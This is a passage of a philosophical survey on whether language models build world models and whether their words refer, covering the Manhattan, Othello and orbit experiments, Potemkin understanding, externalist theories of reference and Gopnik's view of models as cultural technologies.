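### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

A program can get almost every next step right without keeping any record of the situation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

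They proposed a harder test. If two different series of turns bring a taxi to the same corner, the same routes are possible from there, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. They trained networks on directions for journeys between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. The network trained on the shortest routes did very well on the usual measures. Nearly all its turns were legal, it found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's vectors 91 per cent of the time. But it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the new test.

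The researchers then replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones to create detours. This table gives the percentage of journeys that still followed real streets to the destination.

| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random journeys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 99 |
| 10% | 8 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 97 |
| 75% | 0 | 74 |

The network in the right-hand column was trained on far more varied routes and performed much better, but it scored only 0.50 on the test with two routes to one corner. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted its directions, some streets had impossible orientations and others had to pass over the streets in between.

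This weakens any argument that relies on probes alone, because a probe had found the right intersection in a network whose map made no sense. It weakens the original Othello result less. On the same kind of test, the Othello network trained on random games did well and played almost perfectly after detours, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games and shortest routes both leave out most of what could happen, so a network can predict them without learning how the rest of the board or city fits together.

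The same researchers gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough information to determine the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further clues could be true often differed between the two sets. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on this test, and the best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53.

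### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but it took Isaac Newton to find the law of force behind their orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also gets as far as Newton. They trained one on 10 million simulated series of positions, and it became extremely accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

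F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

The network predicted forces poorly. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions, and the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not include distance. When the researchers instead gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from that program's predictions every time.

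A small planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the orbit alone might not have given the network a fair chance of working out the force. But Vafa and colleagues had also included two correct values of the force from each test orbit, which meant the network only had to work out how the force changed with distance. The results were no better when they tried pairs of bodies with similar masses.

They ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with numbers for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. The models could have worked out the missing numbers with Newton's law of gravitation, because within one orbit the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant. In the sample prompt, a planet at (−26.06, −7.01) has the value 0.0000290767.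 Multiplying this by the squared distance, 728.26, gives about 0.0212, and the next labelled position gives about the same result. Most of the models' answers were still poor.

All three models could surely have recited the law, but they failed to recognise that it applied. They are now several generations old, and five solar systems is a small sample. The larger experiment is better evidence, but only about what a network learns from prediction alone. A network that hasn't learned Newton's law may still understand something about planets, as Kepler did without it.

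The 2025 paper also reports a test on Othello. The researchers gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on 100 examples at a time to see whether they would give the same label to different series of moves that lead to the same board. The transformer that had already learned Othello did no better than an untrained one. It tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves, which suggests that it had recorded as much of the board as it needed for its task and not always more.

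But another result in the paper is evidence that the transformer that had learned Othello represents the board, because something it had learned about the board helped it with a new task. After further training to report which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer that started from scratch.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

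*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, published in 2025 by Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan, takes its name from the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In its best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and said so when asked.

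The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed on about 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. They did better at judging whether something was an example, but were still wrong more than a quarter of the time, when guessing would be wrong half the time.

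People who can define a concept well can usually use it. The study suggests that this is less true of language models, presumably because definitions are common in their training text and a model can learn to produce them without learning to use the concepts. The models tested dated from 2024 and early 2025. In a related test of whether models agreed with their own examples, o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step, contradicted itself far less often than GPT-4o, which suggests that training can reduce this weakness.

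Psychologists' tests of whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs raise the same difficulty. In one, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many problems of this general kind as six-year-olds do. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person would believe the label. A later study traced many such errors to the model's failure to work out what the person could see, rather than to an inability to keep track of beliefs. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers stated that anyone can see into a transparent bag.

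### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to reconcile these mixed results. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

In conceptual understanding, a model represents different appearances of one thing with a single feature. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they set this feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The features for "small" and "opposite" that work in three languages are also examples of conceptual understanding. The Potemkin results are evidence against it, or at least show that a model can define a concept without being able to apply it.

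State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. Some of these facts stay fixed, such as that Dallas is in Texas. Others change, such as the colours of the discs on an Othello board, so the model has to update its record of them. The Manhattan networks have part of this understanding, since they track where the taxi is but not how the streets connect.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a circle of 113 steps. On this circle, 55 + 71 is 13, because the ordinary sum, 126, is 13 more than a full turn. The network first memorised the sums in its training set and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through that set, it began to get nearly all the new sums right too.

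When the researchers examined its parameters, they found that it had come to treat each number as an angle. One step is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2. These add up to 401.4 degrees, which is the same direction as 41.4 degrees, or 13 steps. The network carries out the addition with formulas from trigonometry such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

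It does this at five frequencies at once, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them. The orbit network, by contrast, made many accurate predictions but had no single law connecting them when it had to predict something else.

A single model can contain all of these and much cruder mechanisms, often working in parallel on the same question. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix". Other researchers have found a mechanism in language models that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the sentences sound can outweigh it. On this account, one can't say in general whether a model understands, because that depends on which mechanism produced a particular answer.

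The account explains well why the same models look so capable in some studies and so confused in others. But the word "understanding" applies partly because the account defines it as grasping connections. This is close to what was earlier called grasping how words relate to one another, and it leaves open whether anything in the model grasps what the words refer to.

### Is a matching structure about anything?

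The evidence rules out the strong claim that language models only record which words occur near which others. A model trained on lists of Othello moves represents the board, which the lists don't describe, and no count of neighbouring words explains why swapping a model's internal representation of Texas for that of California makes it answer "Sacramento". Calling the board a "pattern" in the move lists, because it summarises them very efficiently, uses the word so broadly that finding patterns no longer contrasts with knowing something about the situation.

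A follower of Searle can accept all of this. The man in the room could do the network's arithmetic on paper and produce numbers that match an Othello board without knowing they had anything to do with a game. The researchers label the boards, train the probe and read the result, so the numbers would be about a board only to them, just as the words on a menu are about hamburgers only to someone who can read them.

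Beckmann and Queloz discuss a related objection about climate models. A climate model can contain a jet stream even though no programmer defined a variable for it, and a suitable program could find it in the numbers, but nobody thinks the model understands jet streams. They reply that Othello-GPT represents the board in a simple form and that its moves depend on that representation. This does not fully answer the objection, because altering the simulated jet stream would also change the forecast. A structure can therefore match the world and affect the output without anyone thinking that the model understands.

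Functionalists hold that something is a mental state because of its role in a system, meaning what causes it and what it causes. They can reply to Searle's follower that changing the vectors changes which moves the model predicts as legal, whether or not a researcher interprets them. To the climate objection, they can answer that the simulated jet stream has only one role, while the features in a language model take part in answering questions, translating and drawing inferences, and can be wrong. Beckmann and Queloz cite the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière on this last point. Because training keeps whatever improves prediction, it can give an internal state the function of representing a particular thing, and the state then misrepresents when anything else activates it.

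If a follower of Searle says that something must still grasp the structure as being about the board, a functionalist can ask what that something is. If it is another structure, then something would have to grasp that structure too, and the same is true of the neurons in a human brain. Searle would answer that people know from their own case that they grasp meanings, however their brains do it. That is a fair reason to think that grasping is real, but it doesn't help us tell which other systems do it.

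The functionalist finds it harder to say what the structure is about. Suppose we rename every square in Othello after the one diagonally opposite through the centre, so that A1 becomes H8 and C5 becomes F4. Every legal game is still legal, because the starting position looks the same after half a turn. The lists of moves therefore can't show which corner the token A1 stands for. That depends on how players agreed to label the board.

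Using the function of an internal state to decide what it represents leaves a similar doubt. Training rewarded the Othello network for predicting moves, so its internal states might have the function of representing the board or only of representing which moves are legal. The 2025 tests suggest that the network sometimes keeps only enough information to determine the legal moves. Similarly, the Golden Gate feature could be about the bridge or only about what people write and photograph when the bridge is their subject.

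## Do a model's words refer because human words do?

"A1" refers to a particular corner of an Othello board because players agreed to call it that, and many philosophers think ordinary words work in a similar way. This view, called externalism about meaning, holds that what a word refers to depends partly on history, community and environment, not only on what is in the speaker's head. If it is right, a language model's word "hamburger" might refer to hamburgers even if nothing inside the model connects the two, because the people who wrote its training text had already made that connection.

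### Feynman, water and elm trees

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held versions of an older theory, according to which a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke objected that speakers often have too little information, or the wrong information. For example, some people's only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb. When they say so, they are saying something false about Einstein, not something true about whoever did invent it.

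Kripke suggested that names work through chains of use. Someone fixes what a name refers to, usually in the presence of its bearer, and other people pass it on. Parents name a baby Richard Feynman and talk about him to their friends, who talk about him to others. Someone who eventually overhears the name in a marketplace can use it to refer to Feynman, even if they have forgotten where they heard of him and couldn't tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. Kripke added that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you have started a new chain. This condition causes most of the difficulty for language models, because it is unclear whether they intend anything.

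Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of things. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but a different compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same. Before anyone knew any chemistry, speakers on both planets would say "water" on the same occasions and have the same beliefs about it. But Putnam held that the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids that the two communities have been drinking and talking about. The word referred to H₂O on Earth even before chemists analysed the liquid, because they discovered what water was rather than giving the word a new meaning.

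Putnam's other example comes from everyday life. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech and would describe both as just large trees. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, they are still wrong. Their word "beech" refers to beeches partly because they defer to experts who know the difference.

For externalists, the history of how people have used a name also rules out the earlier reading on which "Maria" refers to the hamburger.

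### Ants, Luke and a language model

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. They begin with a picnic at which ants happen to trace a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. Luke's message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but it is still about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants' pattern isn't about anyone.

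Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Luke's knowledge about Peano can't be the difference. Suppose he had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting only of the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His only substantial belief about Peano would then be false, and it would fit Gödel. On the older theory, his word "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true, which is clearly wrong. It doesn't help to say that Luke means the man whose contemporaries called him "Peano", because we can imagine that they called him something else and that he got the name later.

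Now suppose a language model learns from the same article and produces the same false sentence. A sceptic would compare it with the ants, because it has never met Peano or tasted an apple and has received only form, which does not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that form does not determine reference, but they deny that the model has received only form, because its training text consists of words that people had used to refer to things. The text has that history whether or not the model can trace it. Luke can't trace it either, and wrongly believes that it leads back to the person who proved the theorem.

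Bender and Koller used the story of the octopus to argue that a system cannot learn the relation between words and meanings from form alone. Mandelkern and Linzen do not quite reply to this. They ask whether the system's words stand in such a relation, which is possible even if the system has not learned it. They also leave open whether the model itself refers to anything. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green illustrates the difference between what a speaker refers to and what the speaker's words refer to. A neighbour admires "that deerhound", but the dog is actually a wolfhound. She refers to the wolfhound, although her words refer to a different breed.

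For Mandelkern and Linzen, the main question is whether a language model belongs to the linguistic community. They think a model looks much more like Luke than like the ants, because it uses words in conversation in ordinary ways. They treat this as only initial evidence and discuss two conditions a model might fail to meet.

To refer with a word, a speaker may need to draw the right inferences from it. People who can't recognise an elm still know that an elm is a tree, and someone who drew no such inferences might not really be using the word. Mandelkern and Linzen don't see this as a great obstacle for language models, because models learn exactly these kinds of relations between words.

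Intention is a harder condition. A speaker may need only an implicit intention to use a word as others do, of the kind a young child might have. Luke has this intention, but ants do not. Requiring speakers to think consciously about their community's use of a name would be too strict, because hardly anyone does. It would also be too strict to require that Luke intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, since that would again pick out Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have the implicit intention, because some philosophers think that intentions require consciousness or goals of one's own. They do warn against demanding more of models than of children.

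They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably say that Izzy has joined our linguistic community and can refer to Peano.

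The example is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about language models, because we naturally imagine that Izzy wants to get out, so he seems to have the kind of intention that a model may lack.

### Does passing on a name require an intention?

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (June 2025), Koch tries to show that a model's words can refer even if the model has no intentions. He makes his task harder by assuming that current models have no mental states at all, and then asks what Kripke's condition is for.

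Koch distinguishes learning a name from using it later. People who already know the name "Obama" say it more or less automatically, without intending each time to conform to what others mean by it. They only need to have no intention of using it differently, a requirement that a system without intentions meets trivially. When someone first learns a name, however, something has to ensure that their future use will continue the existing one. In people, this is an intention. In a language model, Koch argues, it is the design, because engineers build the model to use words as its training text does. The model cannot decide to give a name a new referent, for example by calling an aardvark "Napoleon". Koch concludes that names in the model's output refer to what they refer to in the training text, and he extends this to many words for kinds of things.

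Green replied to Koch in August 2025. He agrees that a model's words refer but finds Koch's argument needlessly controversial. He doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as the people who wrote the training text. A model builds vectors from statistics, which people do not appear to do, and someone who calls a beach ball red can usually see the ball. Koch's argument also covers only names and words for kinds, leaving out words like "all", "not" and "might".

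Green's alternative draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, in which someone utters words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, whether or not they know what the words mean. For example, Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The sentence would still mean that the dog barks, and he might say something true without knowing what he had said. If dust settled on a countertop in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green argues that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. If a model's training text uses "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Onassis, the name is ambiguous in the model's output, just as it is when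 people use it.

In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that Green has misunderstood him. Koch says he meant that engineers design models to continue human uses of words, not that models do this by the same mechanism as people or can do everything people do with words.

Koch then argues that phatic acts require intentions after all. A speaker who coughs and happens to make a sound like "go" has not said "go". If models have no intentions, they cannot perform phatic acts. Koch also imagines making up the name "Buguhajorishka", which someone happens to have. He has not referred to this person, even though he uses English grammar correctly, because grammar is not specific enough to connect a name with one person rather than another.

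Koch's argument is stronger than Green's. Green could say that "Buguhajorishka" was not a word when Koch made it up, because it did not come from any language's vocabulary. But to decide whether a sound belongs to a vocabulary, we would have to ask where the speaker got it, so Green would still need Kripke's chain.

Koch's claim about design is also less secure than he suggests. Initial training rewards a model for predicting text, and preserves a name's reference only as a by-product. This works well for Peano, because a model that confused him with Gödel would make worse predictions. It may work badly for the many people called John Smith, because a model could easily combine their lives into one biography, and the name would then trace back to no single person. A name the model invents has no earlier use to continue.

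### Designers, readers and public language

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that the model's output can be true or false, but he thinks the meaning comes from the intentions of the model's designers. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, to which their bank sends messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, but each message refers to one of them because a customer filled in a form and the bank set up a system to use it. Similarly, a thermostat intends nothing, but its display can give the correct temperature because people designed it to do so. Wheeler argues that people likewise designed ChatGPT to produce true answers.

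Wheeler denies that Kripke's chains run through the training text. In his view, training uses the text only as data about sequences of words, just as someone could count the "ands" in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. This comparison is misleading because the number of "ands" in a book has little to do with its subject, whereas the word that follows "Peano was born in" usually depends on where Peano was born and on the writer's knowing it. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's account of how it works, though he recognises that this account comes from published descriptions, not introspection.

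His proposal is close to Searle's view that the apparent intentionality of computers belongs to the people who program and use them. It fits a finished chatbot better than a model with only its initial training, which will continue a false article as readily as a true one.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend externalism about AI but, as Mandelkern and Linzen report, think the standard theories are too biased towards human beings to apply to it. Roughly, they instead favour interpreting a system's output in the way that would give its audience the most knowledge. If most of a model's sentences about "Peano" are true of Peano and false of everyone else, its readers learn more by taking the name to refer to him. No individual reader decides this, because it depends on the facts about Peano. However, the proposal seems to give the wrong result for a system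 whose only sentence about "Peano" is the one that Luke sent, because its readers would learn more if the name referred to Gödel.

Jumbly Grindrod's *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024) focuses on public language. Grindrod thinks it is a mistake to begin by asking whether a model has mental states with content. Words belong to a language that existed before any particular speaker, so a theory of what words mean may require less of the speaker than a theory of thought does. He draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished people who know the bearer of a name, and so keep its use tied to that person, from people who only take part in the practice of using the name. Nearly everyone who mentions Peano today is in the second group. If a language model is too, its lack of acquaintance with Peano does not set it apart from most people who use his name.

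This is probably the simplest explanation of why a model's words refer, because it relies on something that human speakers need anyway. If it is right, the fact that the words refer implies little about the model, since their reference comes mostly from the public language.

### Do words refer, or only people?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject this debate's assumption that words refer. As internalists, they explain meaning by what happens in people's minds and brains. In their view, it is people who refer, by using words together with their intentions and their internal models of the world. They argue that language models lack the mental structures this requires, so neither the models nor their words can refer.

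Baggio and Murphy also argue that chains of use could at best explain how a small part of the vocabulary refers. "Peano" and "water" may lead back to something in the world, but it's hard to say what "democracy" would lead back to. Words like "here" and "now" need a speaker who is somewhere at some time, and a language model has no obvious location. This is a reasonable limit on the theory, but it leaves open whether a model's names and words for natural kinds refer.

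Baggio and Murphy's most interesting example is a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. Suppose it becomes as fluent and accurate as a model trained on Wikipedia. They consider it fairly obvious that this would have no philosophical significance. Externalists can agree, because on their view the words of the model trained on Wikipedia refer, while this model's words refer to nothing. Internalists have trouble explaining the difference. Baggio and Murphy say that Luke's message differs from the ants' trail because of the internal states of the person reading it. But a reader who mistook the trail for a message would have much the same internal states, even though the ants had not said anything.

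Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to check what models write. If a model's biography of Peano states that he taught in Bologna, we should be able to call that false. They therefore suggest that a model's output can be *about* something without referring to it. A model's summary of articles on electrons is about electrons because the same claims would be about electrons if a person had made them. For fact-checking, this gives much the same results as externalism, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about what reference is in people.

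### Can internal states refer?

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask in *The Vector Grounding Problem* whether a model's internal states refer, rather than the words it produces. This is closer to the question of whether the Golden Gate feature is about the bridge or only about what people write.

They point out that people use "grounding" for at least five things: connecting a word to the thing it refers to, to sensory experience, to other words, to what the other person in a conversation has understood, or to facts stored in a database. Only a connection to the thing itself would solve Harnad's problem. His own solution uses the senses to link one representation to another, but it doesn't explain what makes the sensory representation of a horse about horses.

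In a recent blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that an internal state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about that thing, possibly through a long and indirect chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying this information helped the system.

Both conditions are necessary. Smoke carries information about fire, but nothing selected it to do so, so smoke without fire is not a mistake. A fire alarm's job is to detect fires, so it is wrong when it goes off without one. Correlation alone can't explain how a state can misrepresent something, but the second condition can.

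Language models meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière see nothing odd about this indirect link to the world, because people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books. They admit, however, that a model trained only on text depends on other minds for all its information, while people do not.

For the second condition, they rely mainly on the later training that rewards helpful and accurate answers. Suppose a model sometimes names Sydney as the capital of Australia and sometimes Canberra, and the people rating its answers prefer Canberra. Training will then strengthen the internal states that lead to "Canberra". These states carry information about which city is the capital, and training keeps them because that information makes the answers correct. Training has therefore selected them for tracking a fact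 about Australia, not only for predicting what someone would write.

The argument is plausible, but raters reward what they believe, and perhaps also what they like to hear. Where they are often wrong, training may select states that track their opinions. The argument is stronger where a computer checks the answer, as in programming, because success then depends on whether the program works. It is also unclear how much this training changes the model. If Schüle is right that it mostly steers the output, the relevant internal states arose earlier, during text prediction, and feedback at most helped to preserve them.

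Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as when a network keeps a record of a game board because this helps it predict moves. The earlier doubt about Othello applies here, since the record's function may be only to track which moves are legal.

On their account, a camera and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to refer. A model that receives pixels might learn only patterns among pixels. A language model that sends commands to a separate robot does not come to refer just because the robot moves. But when a single system learns from images, movements and the results of its own actions, as some recent robots do, training selects internal states because they help the system change the world in the intended way.

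Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that any of this shows that a model understands language. Havlík asks what reference is worth without understanding. It would at least mean that the model's internal states can be right or wrong about the world, whether or not anyone interprets them. But the standard is low. A reader of the blog post pointed out that engineers also adjust devices that keep machines running at a steady speed, so that the devices' internal states guide them successfully. If that is enough for reference, many things that understand nothing can also refer.

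### How a chain of use gets into the parameters

A chain of use may explain why "Paris" in a model's output refers to Paris, but not how the model uses the word sensibly. Rhee (2026) tries to explain this in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Rhee objects to picturing reference as a single hook between a word and a thing. People connect "Paris" with the Louvre, the French government, a childhood holiday or the Olympics, and no two people have quite the same associations. They still talk about the same city because they can tell it apart from others, correct one another's mistakes and recognise it when it comes up again. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and associations a referential profile.

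A language model has no childhood holidays, but people's writing carries traces of how they use their profiles. They write that the Louvre is in Paris, and they correct anyone who says that Paris is the capital of Germany. One such sentence would hardly affect a model's parameters, but when the same relations recur in descriptions, questions and corrections, training adjusts the parameters to reflect them.

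The resulting profile is spread over many parameters, which also serve other profiles. Attention lets the model use different parts of the profile in different contexts. After "the capital of France is", the model needs to treat Paris as a seat of government. If the passage is about Paris, Texas, it needs to suppress most of what it has learned about the French city. Rhee cites features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge as indirect evidence that models contain such profiles. He thinks any reference the profiles have is derivative, because it comes entirely from human dealings with the world.

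A profile explains how a model can distinguish two places called Paris. But it consists of relations among words and internal states and can't by itself determine which things those relations are about, so Rhee still needs the history to do that.

### Two identical models

Twin Earth shows that models with different histories can have identical parameters. Suppose engineers on each planet train a language model on texts from before anyone knew the chemistry of water, and the texts on the two planets are the same, letter for letter. If both models start with the same random parameters and receive the texts in the same order, training will adjust both in the same way, and their final parameters will be identical.

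This case is cleaner than Putnam's because two computer files can be exactly alike, while a person on Earth and their twin would differ inside, since human bodies contain a lot of water.

Both models complete "She was thirsty, so she drank a glass of" with "water". According to externalists, the word refers to H₂O in the Earth model's output and to XYZ in the other's. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the same holds for the models' internal states, because those states carried information about different liquids while training selected them. No probe could detect the difference. If someone copied the file from Earth onto a computer on Twin Earth, that computer could hold two identical files whose words referred to different things. Similarly, two indistinguishable photographs may show different members of a pair of identical twins.

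Wheeler describes a more extreme case, in which a duplicate of a language model comes into existence by accident, without any training on human writing. The duplicate would give the same answers as the original, but Wheeler thinks that nothing it produced would be true, because its output wouldn't derive from anything a person had said or written.

Two models can therefore be internally identical even if they have inherited different references, or if only one has inherited any. This makes inherited reference poor evidence of understanding. The models on Earth and Twin Earth would do equally well on every test, and it would be odd to say that one understood its texts better than the other.

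Human speakers can also refer without understanding much. Luke refers to Peano while knowing nothing true about him, and Green can produce a meaningful sentence in Swahili without knowing that it is about a dog. Similarly, if Chinese speakers wrote the rulebook for the man in the Chinese room, then on most of these accounts the symbol for "hamburger" that he hands out refers to hamburgers. Searle could accept this and still insist that the man does not know what he has written.

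Externalism defeats one argument against language models, that their words must be empty because the models have never encountered the things the words name. But when people ask whether a model grasps what "hamburger" refers to, they are asking whether it has more than a word with the right history. To understand who Peano was, Luke needs to learn something about Peano and be able to use it, rather than have a better chain of use.

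## Does a model only pass on what people have written?

If a model's words refer to things because people used those words first, the rest of what it produces may come from people too. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks it does. She calls language models cultural technologies, tools that, like writing, print and libraries, pass on what people have already thought or found out. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), she asks the economist Tyler Cowen whether he or the Berkeley university library knows more. The library holds more information, but nobody thinks of it as a scholar, or of a written legal code as a lawyer.

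Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, base this view on a distinction between two ways of getting knowledge. People find out about the world by looking, experimenting and forming theories, which new evidence can overturn. They also copy one another, whether or not what they copy is true. Children do both, and sometimes copy even the steps of a demonstration that do nothing. Yiu and colleagues argue that language models only help with copying, because nothing in their training aims at truth. They dislike the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements, since it implies that the model could otherwise tell true from false.

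### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu and colleagues tested the distinction with everyday objects. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass, and can use a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot would work because you can trace around it. The researchers asked which object goes best with a compass (the imitation task) and which one to use to draw the circle (the innovation task). They gave a series of such problems to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. The models' answers sometimes changed with the order of the options, so the researchers tried all six orders and averaged the scores.

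| | Imitation (% correct) | Innovation (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85 | 96 |
| Children | 88 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73 | 59 |
| Claude | 70 | 58 |
| FLAN-T5 | 75 | 46 |
| text-davinci-003 | 60 | 9 |

Random guessing would score 33 per cent. The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, did far worse than that on innovation, because it kept picking objects like the ruler.

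The results fit the researchers' prediction, but they are poor evidence of a lasting limit. OpenAI released GPT-4 within four months of text-davinci-003, and the innovation score rose from 9 to 76. The gap between GPT-4 and the children is about 9 points with a standard error of about 5, so it could partly be chance. The "(Yet)" at the end of the paper's subtitle also suggests that the limit may be temporary. All five models are now several generations old.

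Other experiments used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds who could play with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's experiments to ChatGPT, PaLM and LaMDA, and the models failed to work out the rule. However, the models only read about experiments that the children had chosen for themselves. Some models also cited the researchers' earlier blicket papers as the source of their answers, so it is hard to keep such a test new after publication.

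Yiu and colleagues reason that if a model trained only on text can do something, it must be possible to learn that ability by imitation. This is a sensible way to find out what text can teach. But every success then counts as imitation, so even perfect scores could not refute Gopnik's view that models only imitate.

The same difficulty came up in the Conversations with Tyler interview. Cowen objected that models trained to reason step by step can solve economics problems he has just invented. Gopnik answered that they have picked up the patterns in how people write out their reasoning, which is also roughly how a student learns economics. She said she would be impressed if models designed experiments that led to new discoveries about the world. Cowen thought they already did, in biology. Designing experiments is a better test because an experiment can have a result that nobody has written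 down.

### Prices, grain and lossy summaries

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, extend the comparison from libraries to markets and bureaucracies, which condense information as well as passing it on. The price of a hamburger depends on the supply of beef, the cook's wages, the rent and how many people want lunch. Diners can act on the price without knowing any of this. But the price is a lossy summary. Nobody can recover the details from it, because nine dollars might reflect expensive beef and a low rent, or the reverse. Gross domestic product similarly reduces a whole economy to one number.

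Farrell and colleagues think of a language model as a lossy summary of its training text, like a JPEG of a photograph. People can also use the model to rearrange what it summarises, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine.

In *AI as social technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) look more closely at what summaries leave out. Merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher grade, at the farmers' expense.

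Language models have blind spots because training lowers their average error. Suppose one token in a million comes from passages on a rare subject. Lowering the loss on those tokens by 1 reduces the average loss by 0.000001, whereas lowering the loss on every token by 0.001 reduces it a thousand times as much. Farrell and Shalizi therefore expect models to do worst in rare or new situations, possibly without warning.

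None of this shows that a model understands nothing. Human memory is lossy too, and so is Newton's law of gravitation, which leaves out nearly everything about the planets. Farrell and Shalizi themselves apply the idea to macaques, which keep rough track of who could beat whom in a fight. So their case against treating models as agents must depend on something else models lack.

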